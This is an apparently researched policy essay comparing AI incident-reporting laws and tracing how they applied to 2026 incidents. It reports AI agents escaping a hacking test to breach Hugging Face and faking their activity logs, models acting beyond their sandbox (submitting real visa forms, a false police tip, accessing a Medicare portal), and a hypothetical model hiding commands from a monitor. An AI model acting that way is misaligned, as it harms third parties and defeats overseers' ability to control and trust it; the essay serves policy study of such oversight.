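New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a normal reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reporting period can also begin earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a New York developer must report if it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one definitely has. This removes a reason for developers to investigate slowly. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*).

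New York's law is stricter than California's but looser than the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That bill would have made developers report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It set critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and developers would have had to report even if no such harm had occurred. It would also have allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the state to follow California, and legislators agreed to adopt California's definition of a reportable incident while keeping their 72-hour deadline. The change removed most of the requirement to report near misses.

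Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states. From January 2027, developers must report within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act is much narrower than the Daily Herald suggested when it wrote that companies would have to report "any incidents that could cause harm".

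Illinois mainly adds a requirement that large developers undergo an annual independent audit, starting in January 2028. No other American law requires one (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). California decided in September 2026 to regulate who may audit AI companies, but it still does not require the companies to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

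The Illinois audit will be a limited check on incident reporting. METR notes that the auditor checks whether a company followed the procedures in one section of the Act, which covers its published safety plan and its reports on new models. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would probably see whether a company has a process for handling incidents, because the safety plan must describe one. But the law does not tell the auditor to look for unreported incidents, as the inspector general's reviewers did in American hospitals.

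Each state has therefore tightened something the previous one left alone, but all three use nearly the same reporting threshold, and a shorter deadline makes no difference to an event that falls below it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own safety plans, but a weaker one for the incident definition, which is itself a detailed rule that three legislatures would now have to amend. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, New York's new AI office can add duties such as follow-up reports without a new statute, which partly solves the problem there.

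### China

China has no single law on AI incidents, but two sets of rules require reports. One set, the 2023 measures on generative AI, requires a company that finds its service producing illegal content to stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. Illegal content includes material that the government considers a threat to state power or social stability, so a forbidden answer about politics could trigger a report when bad medical advice might not. The measures set no deadline in hours. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, which leaves out research and internal use.

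The second set of rules covers cybersecurity incidents of all kinds. A 2023 draft would have made every network operator report a serious incident within an hour. The final version, in force since 1 November 2025, keeps the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure but gives most companies four hours. An incident qualifies if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or directly costs more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The operator must send an analysis of the causes within 30 days after dealing with the incident.

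These are the shortest deadlines of any regime covered here, and they would apply to an AI company whose agent caused a large enough breach on its own network. Like the financial threshold for American drone crashes, the Chinese figures leave little room to argue about whether an incident must be reported. They do not cover an AI system that behaves dangerously without causing a loss. Unlike California's law, the final measures offer some leniency to operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

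### No general duty in American federal law

No federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A bill before Congress would create such a duty, and federal guidance from October 2026 deals with control incidents but does not bind companies. Developers therefore have to work out whether an older rule applies.

The most important of these rules comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, also list state laws on leaks of personal data and federal rules for healthcare and finance. They conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may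 have no clear duty to disclose it if no investor, consumer or data is affected. Under the SEC's rule, a break-in that is material to a small firm could also be trivial to one worth a trillion dollars, even if the model responsible at the larger firm was far more dangerous.

California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would count as breaking California's law. This could let California enforce guidance that no federal agency can enforce, but only against companies that opted in.

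### The automated vehicle order

One federal order did require companies to report crashes involving a technology that relies on AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which covered driverless cars and ordinary cars with systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The manufacturer or operator had to report a crash within one day of learning of it if the system was running within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed a tow. Operators of driverless cars had to report less serious crashes every month. NHTSA could fine a company that didn't comply more than $20,000 a day, and it published data on individual crashes.

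The order worked well enough for NHTSA to catch a company that withheld information. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and paid another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

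NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, effective in June. Companies now had five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer had to report a crash just because a vehicle needed a tow, and operators of driverless cars no longer had to report minor crashes that did less than $1,000 of damage. The agency said it was removing unnecessary and duplicative requirements. This argument had some merit, since a report filed within a day of a minor collision rarely contains much analysis.

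The change still counts against the claim that reporting tightens as a technology spreads. When NHTSA issued the order, the public could ride in driverless taxis in only a few places. By the spring of 2025 one company, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Politics explains the change better. In December 2024 Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order, which Tesla disliked. Tesla had filed most of the reports on driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Manufacturers that collected less data had fewer crashes to report, so the order put Tesla at a disadvantage for collecting more.

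### The regimes side by side

The table compares the main regimes on the six measures of strictness. It shows the automated vehicle order as amended in 2025.

| Regime | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who investigates | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers | Serious harm or breach of rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by each country | Provider and national authorities | No individual reports |
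| EU, largest general-purpose models | Developers | Serious harm; under the Code, also security breaches | Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Developer and AI Office | No individual reports |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours | $1 million, large developers only | No outside investigator | Yearly summary from 2027 |
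| New York (from January 2027) | As California | As California | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | No outside investigator | Yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | As California | As California | 72 hours, or 24 | Similar to California | No outside investigator | Summary of yearly audit from 2028 |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Network operators | Losses above fixed amounts | One to four hours | Fines under cybersecurity law | Operator and authorities | No individual reports |
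| US, automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes | Five days or monthly | Daily fines | NHTSA | Data on each crash |

No regime is strictest on every measure. China has the shortest deadlines, Europe has the largest fines, and the vehicle order makes the most information public. The American states have made the least progress on investigation, and none of them has an equivalent of the NTSB.

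### Near misses, training and internal use

Whether developers must report incidents that have not hurt anyone depends heavily on how these laws are worded. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a leading model and offer them for sale, but nobody has yet been hurt as a result. A developer that signed the EU's Code has five days to report the theft. In California the same developer would not have to report it, because theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York's original bill could well have covered the theft, but the final law does not.

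Suppose staff discover that a model has been falsifying its activity records to hide forbidden commands from a monitoring program, and they stop it before anything happens outside the company. This is a near miss and possibly a precursor to something much worse. California requires a report if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The European definition probably does not cover it unless the model also caused a serious security breach. The Code asks for patterns found in monitoring, which can include near misses, but only as background in a report about a serious incident.

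California's rule is the more useful one here, but the company has to judge whether a risk has "materially" increased. American reactor operators spent years arguing over similar words, and the NRC at least had inspectors at every plant. The rule also applies only when a model deceives someone, and it doesn't cover a model that deceives only a customer or another company. If the model had openly switched off the monitoring program, it would have defeated the same safeguard, perhaps more completely, but the company could argue that the model had deceived nobody.

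California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If a model misbehaves halfway through training, while still below that threshold, the company could claim that it is not yet a frontier model. This gap may matter little in practice, because much of the training that teaches a model to act independently comes near the end. The law also exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, and companies could disagree with regulators about what a test was designed to do. If a test of hacking skill leads a model to deceive its developer, the exemption arguably does not apply, because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

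The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so an incident during training can count. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own staff might therefore have no duty under Article 55, at least until it decided to release the model in Europe.

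The three American laws address internal use more directly, because they do not limit critical safety incidents to models on sale. In California, a large developer must also send the emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries might warn the state about a hazard before any incident, but they will omit any danger the company has not recognised.

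In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover a break-in that injured nobody, which the current definition covers only if the model also deceived its developer or did catastrophic damage.

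## How the rules handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents did something unauthorised during training or testing. An executive at the security company Mitiga gives that count in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and puts the true number above 80. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the company.

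Incident reporting rules for the largest developers were already in force in California and the European Union. But GovAI points out that none of the recent incidents became public through a mandatory report.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*).

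OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. The groups reported in late August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI had set limits on the inquiry, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

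Those limits defeated much of the purpose of an accident investigation. When the NTSB investigated the 2025 collision over Washington, its most important findings concerned what the FAA had known and failed to do beforehand. Anthropic planned for METR to independently review two of its incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so there too the company chose its investigator. California's attorney general has opened an investigation of the OpenAI breach and may get further. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

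### Why Europe received a report and California did not

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach did not qualify under three of the law's four kinds of incident, because they require injury or catastrophic damage and it caused neither.

The fourth kind of incident, deception, is a closer call. The agents faked logs while attacking another company during a test of hacking, so the exemption for tests of deception arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs were not evidence of the materially higher catastrophic risk that the law requires. Snow gave his opinion roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings. The office did not sound any more willing to treat the incident as reportable afterwards, and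 a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Legislators had narrowed SB 53 before passing it, so that some categories covered only incidents that caused actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, but SB 1047 did cover models that acted without a user's request in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. New York's original bill might have covered the breach too, since a spokesman for its Senate author said it could include "events that haven't yet led to harm" (San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). The final New York and Illinois laws probably would not have covered it, even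 if they had been in force.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, five days after learning that its models were involved. It probably also mattered that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to that model. Companies sometimes report when they don't have to, so the notification alone doesn't prove that European law required it.

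Even in Europe, the report produced little that outsiders could use. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Older American rules did not fill the gap. The stock market regulator's four-day reporting rule applies to public companies, and OpenAI was private. All 50 states have data breach laws, as Merken and Scarcella note, but they apply only when certain personal information leaks. Cyberattack laws also tend to require the attacked organisation to report, which works badly if it doesn't know about the attack or can't tell whose agent did it.

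### Three clocks

In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes at least three points in time in cases like these: when the incident happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told the people affected. A company can detect an incident slowly and report it quickly, or the reverse.

The clearest example is a false tip to the police. On 18 July Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there as if it might know something about a case (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)). The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

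Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it, 81 in total. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

No AI reporting law covered the tip, because it caused no serious harm. The table applies three existing deadlines to the tip as if a law had covered it.

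| Deadline after discovery | Last day to report the tip | Anthropic's notice on 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | 1 October | Six days late |
| Five days (EU Code, for security breaches) | 3 October | Four days late |
| 15 days (California) | 13 October | Six days early |

All three deadlines run from discovery, so none of them would have shortened the first 72 days, which made up almost nine-tenths of the delay. American reactor operators face stricter deadlines for telephoning the NRC, which run from the event itself. This is reasonable because a control room usually knows at once when a reactor shuts down. An AI developer may have a record of everything its agents did, but nobody reads most of it. A deadline that ran from the incident would give developers a reason to monitor their agents more closely, but it would also put some of them in breach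 before they knew anything had happened.

Anthropic found the tip by reviewing transcripts of its tests. It began in July with cybersecurity tests and later extended the search to other cases in which a model could have reached the internet. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it first looked for more incidents as severe as those it had disclosed in the summer and found none. It then searched for milder ones. A developer that searched less carefully would have had less to disclose, and less to report under a rule whose obligations start when an incident is discovered.

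In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an online portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access and how much came after. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August, at least 69 days after it happened. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

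The date of discovery can also be disputed. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers of Hugging Face a week after the attack ended, but it had seen irregular activity in May, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how it responded. If a legal deadline had applied, a regulator would have had to decide whether it ran from when OpenAI first saw the irregular activity or from when it understood what it had seen. California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but the law does not define how much the developer has to know.

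### The White House demands disclosure

Before October the federal government had mostly relied on promises. On 29 September six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing among other things to work to ensure that their tools did not hack or access systems in unintended ways. On 4 October President Trump, who had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

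Five days later Anthropic published the results of its search, which included the police tip and a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. The State Department said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through its public website and that it had processed none of them (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). One was from May and 19 were from August. PJ Media places the August batch in 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives 2026 for both, which fits Hoefer's account better.

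The same day, the task force responded that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional", but it named no penalty and no way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It also did not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" was. On the six measures of strictness, the demand had a very short deadline and a broad but unclear threshold, and it lacked the other four.

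A White House statement can't create a fine unless a law authorizes it, but the government can put pressure on AI companies in other ways. It buys their products, and the FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers by hiding known dangers. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the task force, said on 12 October that the task force was also considering how officials could check safety claims for themselves (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

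At its first formal meeting that week, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The choice was odd compared with the older industries, where reports usually go to a civilian safety agency. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the system.

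### Control incidents and near misses

The most detailed federal document came out on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two main definitions. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

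These definitions cover much more than California's. They don't require injury, deception or a minimum amount of damage, and an event can count even if nobody outside the company notices. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. The agencies treat those actions as instructed, even though the operator didn't want them.

In the visa application incident, Anthropic had told its model to use a practice form, and no attacker had told it to do anything else, so submitting the real form was uninstructed. The model also went beyond the practice environment, which was at least an implicit limit on the task. It is less clear whether the incident was "significant", because twenty incomplete forms did little harm and a company that preferred not to report them could call them trivial. They would then probably still count as a near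 miss, because a model that looks for a live government website when its practice form fails could submit something more damaging next time.

Under the guidance, a company in this position should preserve its logs, work out what the agent did, check whether similar agents did the same, and tell the State Department. After making any report the law requires, it should voluntarily share the details with NIST and the NSA and explain the agent's behaviour as well as the damage. It should also test its new safeguards before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it.

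Anthropic had already done part of this a week earlier. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and published a report, though it did not name the outside organisations. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. None of the laws on AI incidents seems to have required a report, because the forms hurt nobody, did not deceive Anthropic and were not a serious security breach.

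The false tip to Philadelphia's police sounds worse but is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on random web pages, and said the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. A company could therefore argue that the model had followed its instructions and there was no control incident, although the police would have the same false tip in their records either way. That definition depends on what the operator told the agent to do, so a careless instruction can put a harmful action outside it.

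The Hugging Face breach prompted a similar dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue", because OpenAI had directed them to carry out a hacking task and given them the means. That is a fair criticism of many descriptions of the breach, but the federal definition doesn't require an agent to rebel or to have goals of its own. OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets inside a test, and they attacked a real company outside it, which seems to meet that definition.

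The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar complains that the guidance is for AI developers and offers little to the organisations their agents attack. For example, it doesn't ask developers to monitor the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The complaint is partly right. The guidance does ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them, but victims have no way to make developers do so.

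### Was the breach a focusing event?

The breach of Hugging Face fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and the public and most officials learned of OpenAI's part in it at the same time. It did much less harm than the disasters Birkland studied but still got a great deal of attention. California held a hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

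Attention to the incidents had not led to a binding reporting duty by December 2026. California's experts proposed broader reporting in November, but legislators had not acted on it. The White House accord and the federal guidance are voluntary, and the task force's demand has no stated penalty. The New York and Illinois duties that start in January are binding, but both governors had signed the laws before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

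Some of the federal work had also started earlier. The guidance carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and builds on a workshop that NIST held in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The summer's incidents may have sped up the guidance or shifted its focus to agents that escape from tests, but NIST was going to write something about AI incidents anyway. In June two members of Congress had released a draft bill with transparency rules similar to those of SB 53 (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). If the bill had also used California's definition, it probably would not have covered the breach either.

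The government has produced more plans since then. NIST intends to revise its main guide to handling cyber incidents, possibly adding a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways. It also intends to study what an AI incident report should contain (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). The Justice Department set up a task force in November to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from stealing or misusing American AI (Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*), but the task force does not collect incident reports from developers.

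The response to Three Mile Island was faster at first. In April 1979, within weeks of the accident, the NRC sent bulletins telling plant operators to ensure they would notify it within an hour if a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition. The White House made its demand 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. The NRC's permanent one-hour rule came in February 1980, nearly 11 months after the accident, so it is unfair to expect an equivalent AI rule after only five months. The same interval from the breach of Hugging Face ends in June 2027.

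The NRC already licensed and inspected every commercial reactor and could write a new reporting rule without waiting for Congress, whereas no federal agency licenses AI developers. California's emergency office receives reports but cannot change what counts as a critical safety incident. Creating a binding duty therefore depends on legislators. In Washington, that now means the new Congress, whose members take their seats in January after Democrats won majorities in both houses in November.

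## The case that AI reporting will tighten in the same way

A careful version of the prediction rests on three claims: AI can do more harm than before, it can fail in the ways that led to strict reporting elsewhere, and lawmakers have already begun to tighten the rules. It doesn't rely on growing danger alone, which explained little about when rules changed in the older industries, because danger had nearly always grown, even before some rules were loosened. If all three claims hold, lawmakers will have bills ready when the next serious incident happens.

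### How much more harm AI can do

OpenAI rates how much each of its models could help with cyberattacks. When Ortega wrote in March 2025, the worst rating Ortega could cite was "medium". OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level, on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, a Critical model can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

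These ratings suggest that the worst plausible event has become worse, but they don't show how likely it is. OpenAI grades its own models and changed the scale in 2025. It also limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute points the same way. The institute ran an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026.

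Evidence about the scale of harm is weaker. Bloomberg Government reports that the OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but such counts also rise when journalists pay more attention. Overall, AI's capacity for disruption is very probably rising, mainly because the worst incident it could cause is becoming more severe.

### Ortega's comparison

Ortega argues that AI belongs with reactors and airliners because each could kill thousands of people in its worst case. Some life science research could too, and its figures are the most extreme. Ortega cites an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions of people, although an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union in 1979 killed 68. An AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon or bring down an electricity grid. More speculatively, it might do either against its developer's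 wishes.

Ortega then proposes giving AI developers duties like those in the other sectors. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise intercept the communications of critical infrastructure. After release, the developer finds that someone is using the model for coaching through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack fails.

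This makes many near misses reportable without asking staff to guess how bad things could have become. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" grave harm, and Ortega objects that a response team with no infrastructure expert on call may not know whether it could. Under the proposal, the developer makes much of that judgment in advance. American reactor operators also work from a list. In 2024, for example, a Connecticut plant reported that a containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, though nothing suggested that the core would melt.

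The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, through an emergency phone line or a standard form. The agency could then coordinate a response, examine the model and its logs, and order every relevant developer to correct the same weakness. In Ortega's main example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity workers. The agency finds that he got past the model's safeguards with a new trick, and makes other developers test their safeguards against it. Before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Dulles, nobody had passed on the lessons of earlier incidents in this way.

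A developer would have more to report and face closer investigation as its models became more capable and so more dangerous. If its model could do little harm, it would have little to report, because its claims would seldom weaken.

The proposal has some gaps, most of which Ortega acknowledges. Developers would have a reason to make few claims, so Ortega suggests that the government review each case before release. Ortega does not settle how hard a developer must look for incidents. The proposal also covers only models in public use, so it would probably have missed the breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A similar argument could, however, cover a company's own use of its models.

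### Are similar worst cases enough?

Comparing worst cases gives a reason for strict AI reporting rules, but it doesn't show that legislators will write them. By the figures in Ortega's paper, an escaped pathogen could kill tens of thousands of times as many people as the worst airline accident. Yet many American laboratories have to report accidents with engineered organisms only because their institutions take money from the NIH. A privately funded laboratory generally has no comparable federal duty if the organism isn't on the government's list of dangerous agents.

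A better reason to group AI with the older industries is that one fault can do harm in many places. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw that leads one copy to break out of a test environment may lead thousands to do the same. Such a flaw is much more like a design fault in a drug or an aircraft than like a medical error.

If this argument is right, AI will face strict rules even if no AI system ever kills thousands of people at once. But the link between common causes and strict rules still has to be tested on a new case, and AI will be one.

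### From a volunteer database to binding law

In early 2024 the best-known collection of AI failures was the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compiled largely from news reports. Developers did not have to contribute or respond. Convergence Analysis wrote at the time that the United States had no existing or proposed law on reporting databases for AI incidents.

The following year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and collect data on "adverse AI incidents" such as loss of control (FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). The EU and California have since introduced binding reporting duties, and those in New York and Illinois are about to start. These laws specify who must report, what they must report, how soon, and the penalty for not complying. Those are four of the six measures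 of strictness, and there were no requirements on any of the four before.

Not all AI reporting rules have tightened. The federal order on automated vehicles became looser in 2025, and the EU postponed its reporting duty for high-risk systems. Both concern ordinary products, but the rules for the most capable models have only become tighter so far, which supports the prediction. Those rules are less than two years old, however.

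### Scoring a 2024 forecast

Convergence Analysis also forecast that within two to three years the United States, the EU and China would all have mandatory reporting of "severe" incidents involving AI. These would typically be incidents that cause injury or death, large financial losses, or disruption of critical infrastructure. It added that in many cases the rules might be part of cybersecurity or healthcare law rather than specific to AI.

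That addition makes a great difference to the score, as of December 2026.

| | A duty written for severe AI incidents | Any duty that would cover some of them |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, since August 2025 for the largest models | Yes |
| China | No, its AI rules require reports of illegal content | Yes, the cybersecurity rules of November 2025 |
| United States | In California, but not in federal law | Yes, but already true in 2021 for automated vehicles |

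On the looser reading, the forecast has come true everywhere, but Convergence Analysis deserves little credit for it. When it made the forecast, American carmakers had already been reporting crashes involving automated systems for almost three years, China had published its draft cybersecurity rules, and European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

On the stricter reading, only the EU clearly meets the forecast. I would count the United States as halfway there, because California's law covers most of the leading American developers. A federal law could still pass in time, since the forecast's three-year period ends in 2027. Convergence Analysis also expected thorough reviews after each serious report and large fines for negligence. The EU can now impose such fines, but no American state has to carry out such reviews.

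### The Moran bill

The clearest attempt to fill the federal gap is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June, before the summer's break-ins became public. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Their developers would then have seven days to report after they knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these had occurred:

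- a model tries to deceive its operators, evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access
- someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy itself out
- a model shows capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- a model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
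- one of these nearly happened, and only luck or an outsider prevented it

The Commerce Department could add to the list and would have to require faster reports when serious harm was imminent or continuing. It would tell congressional leaders about those reports within 48 hours.

The bill would require these reports even if nobody was hurt. The theft of a model's weights would be reportable at once, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to an injury. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified too, because the agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act in production. OpenAI would have struggled to claim that exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

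The bill also sets stricter penalties than the state laws, with fines of up to $2 million for each violation and each further day counted as a separate violation. The Commerce Department could demand records and summon witnesses to check compliance. But the bill's seven-day reporting deadline is longer than New York's, and the public would not see the reports.

In exchange, developers would get more protection than any state offers. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to security or public safety. Injured people could still sue using other evidence. These protections largely address the concern of Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who told Bloomberg Government that the threat of litigation could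 cause a reporting mandate to fail. The exchange also resembles the bargains Congress struck over vaccines and cyberattacks, which makes the bill more plausible as future law.

The bill is in a weak position. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee with Moran as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Moran would have to reintroduce it. He is better placed to do that than he was in June, because he and two Democrats now co-chair a House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members.

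### Other bills, and the votes they need

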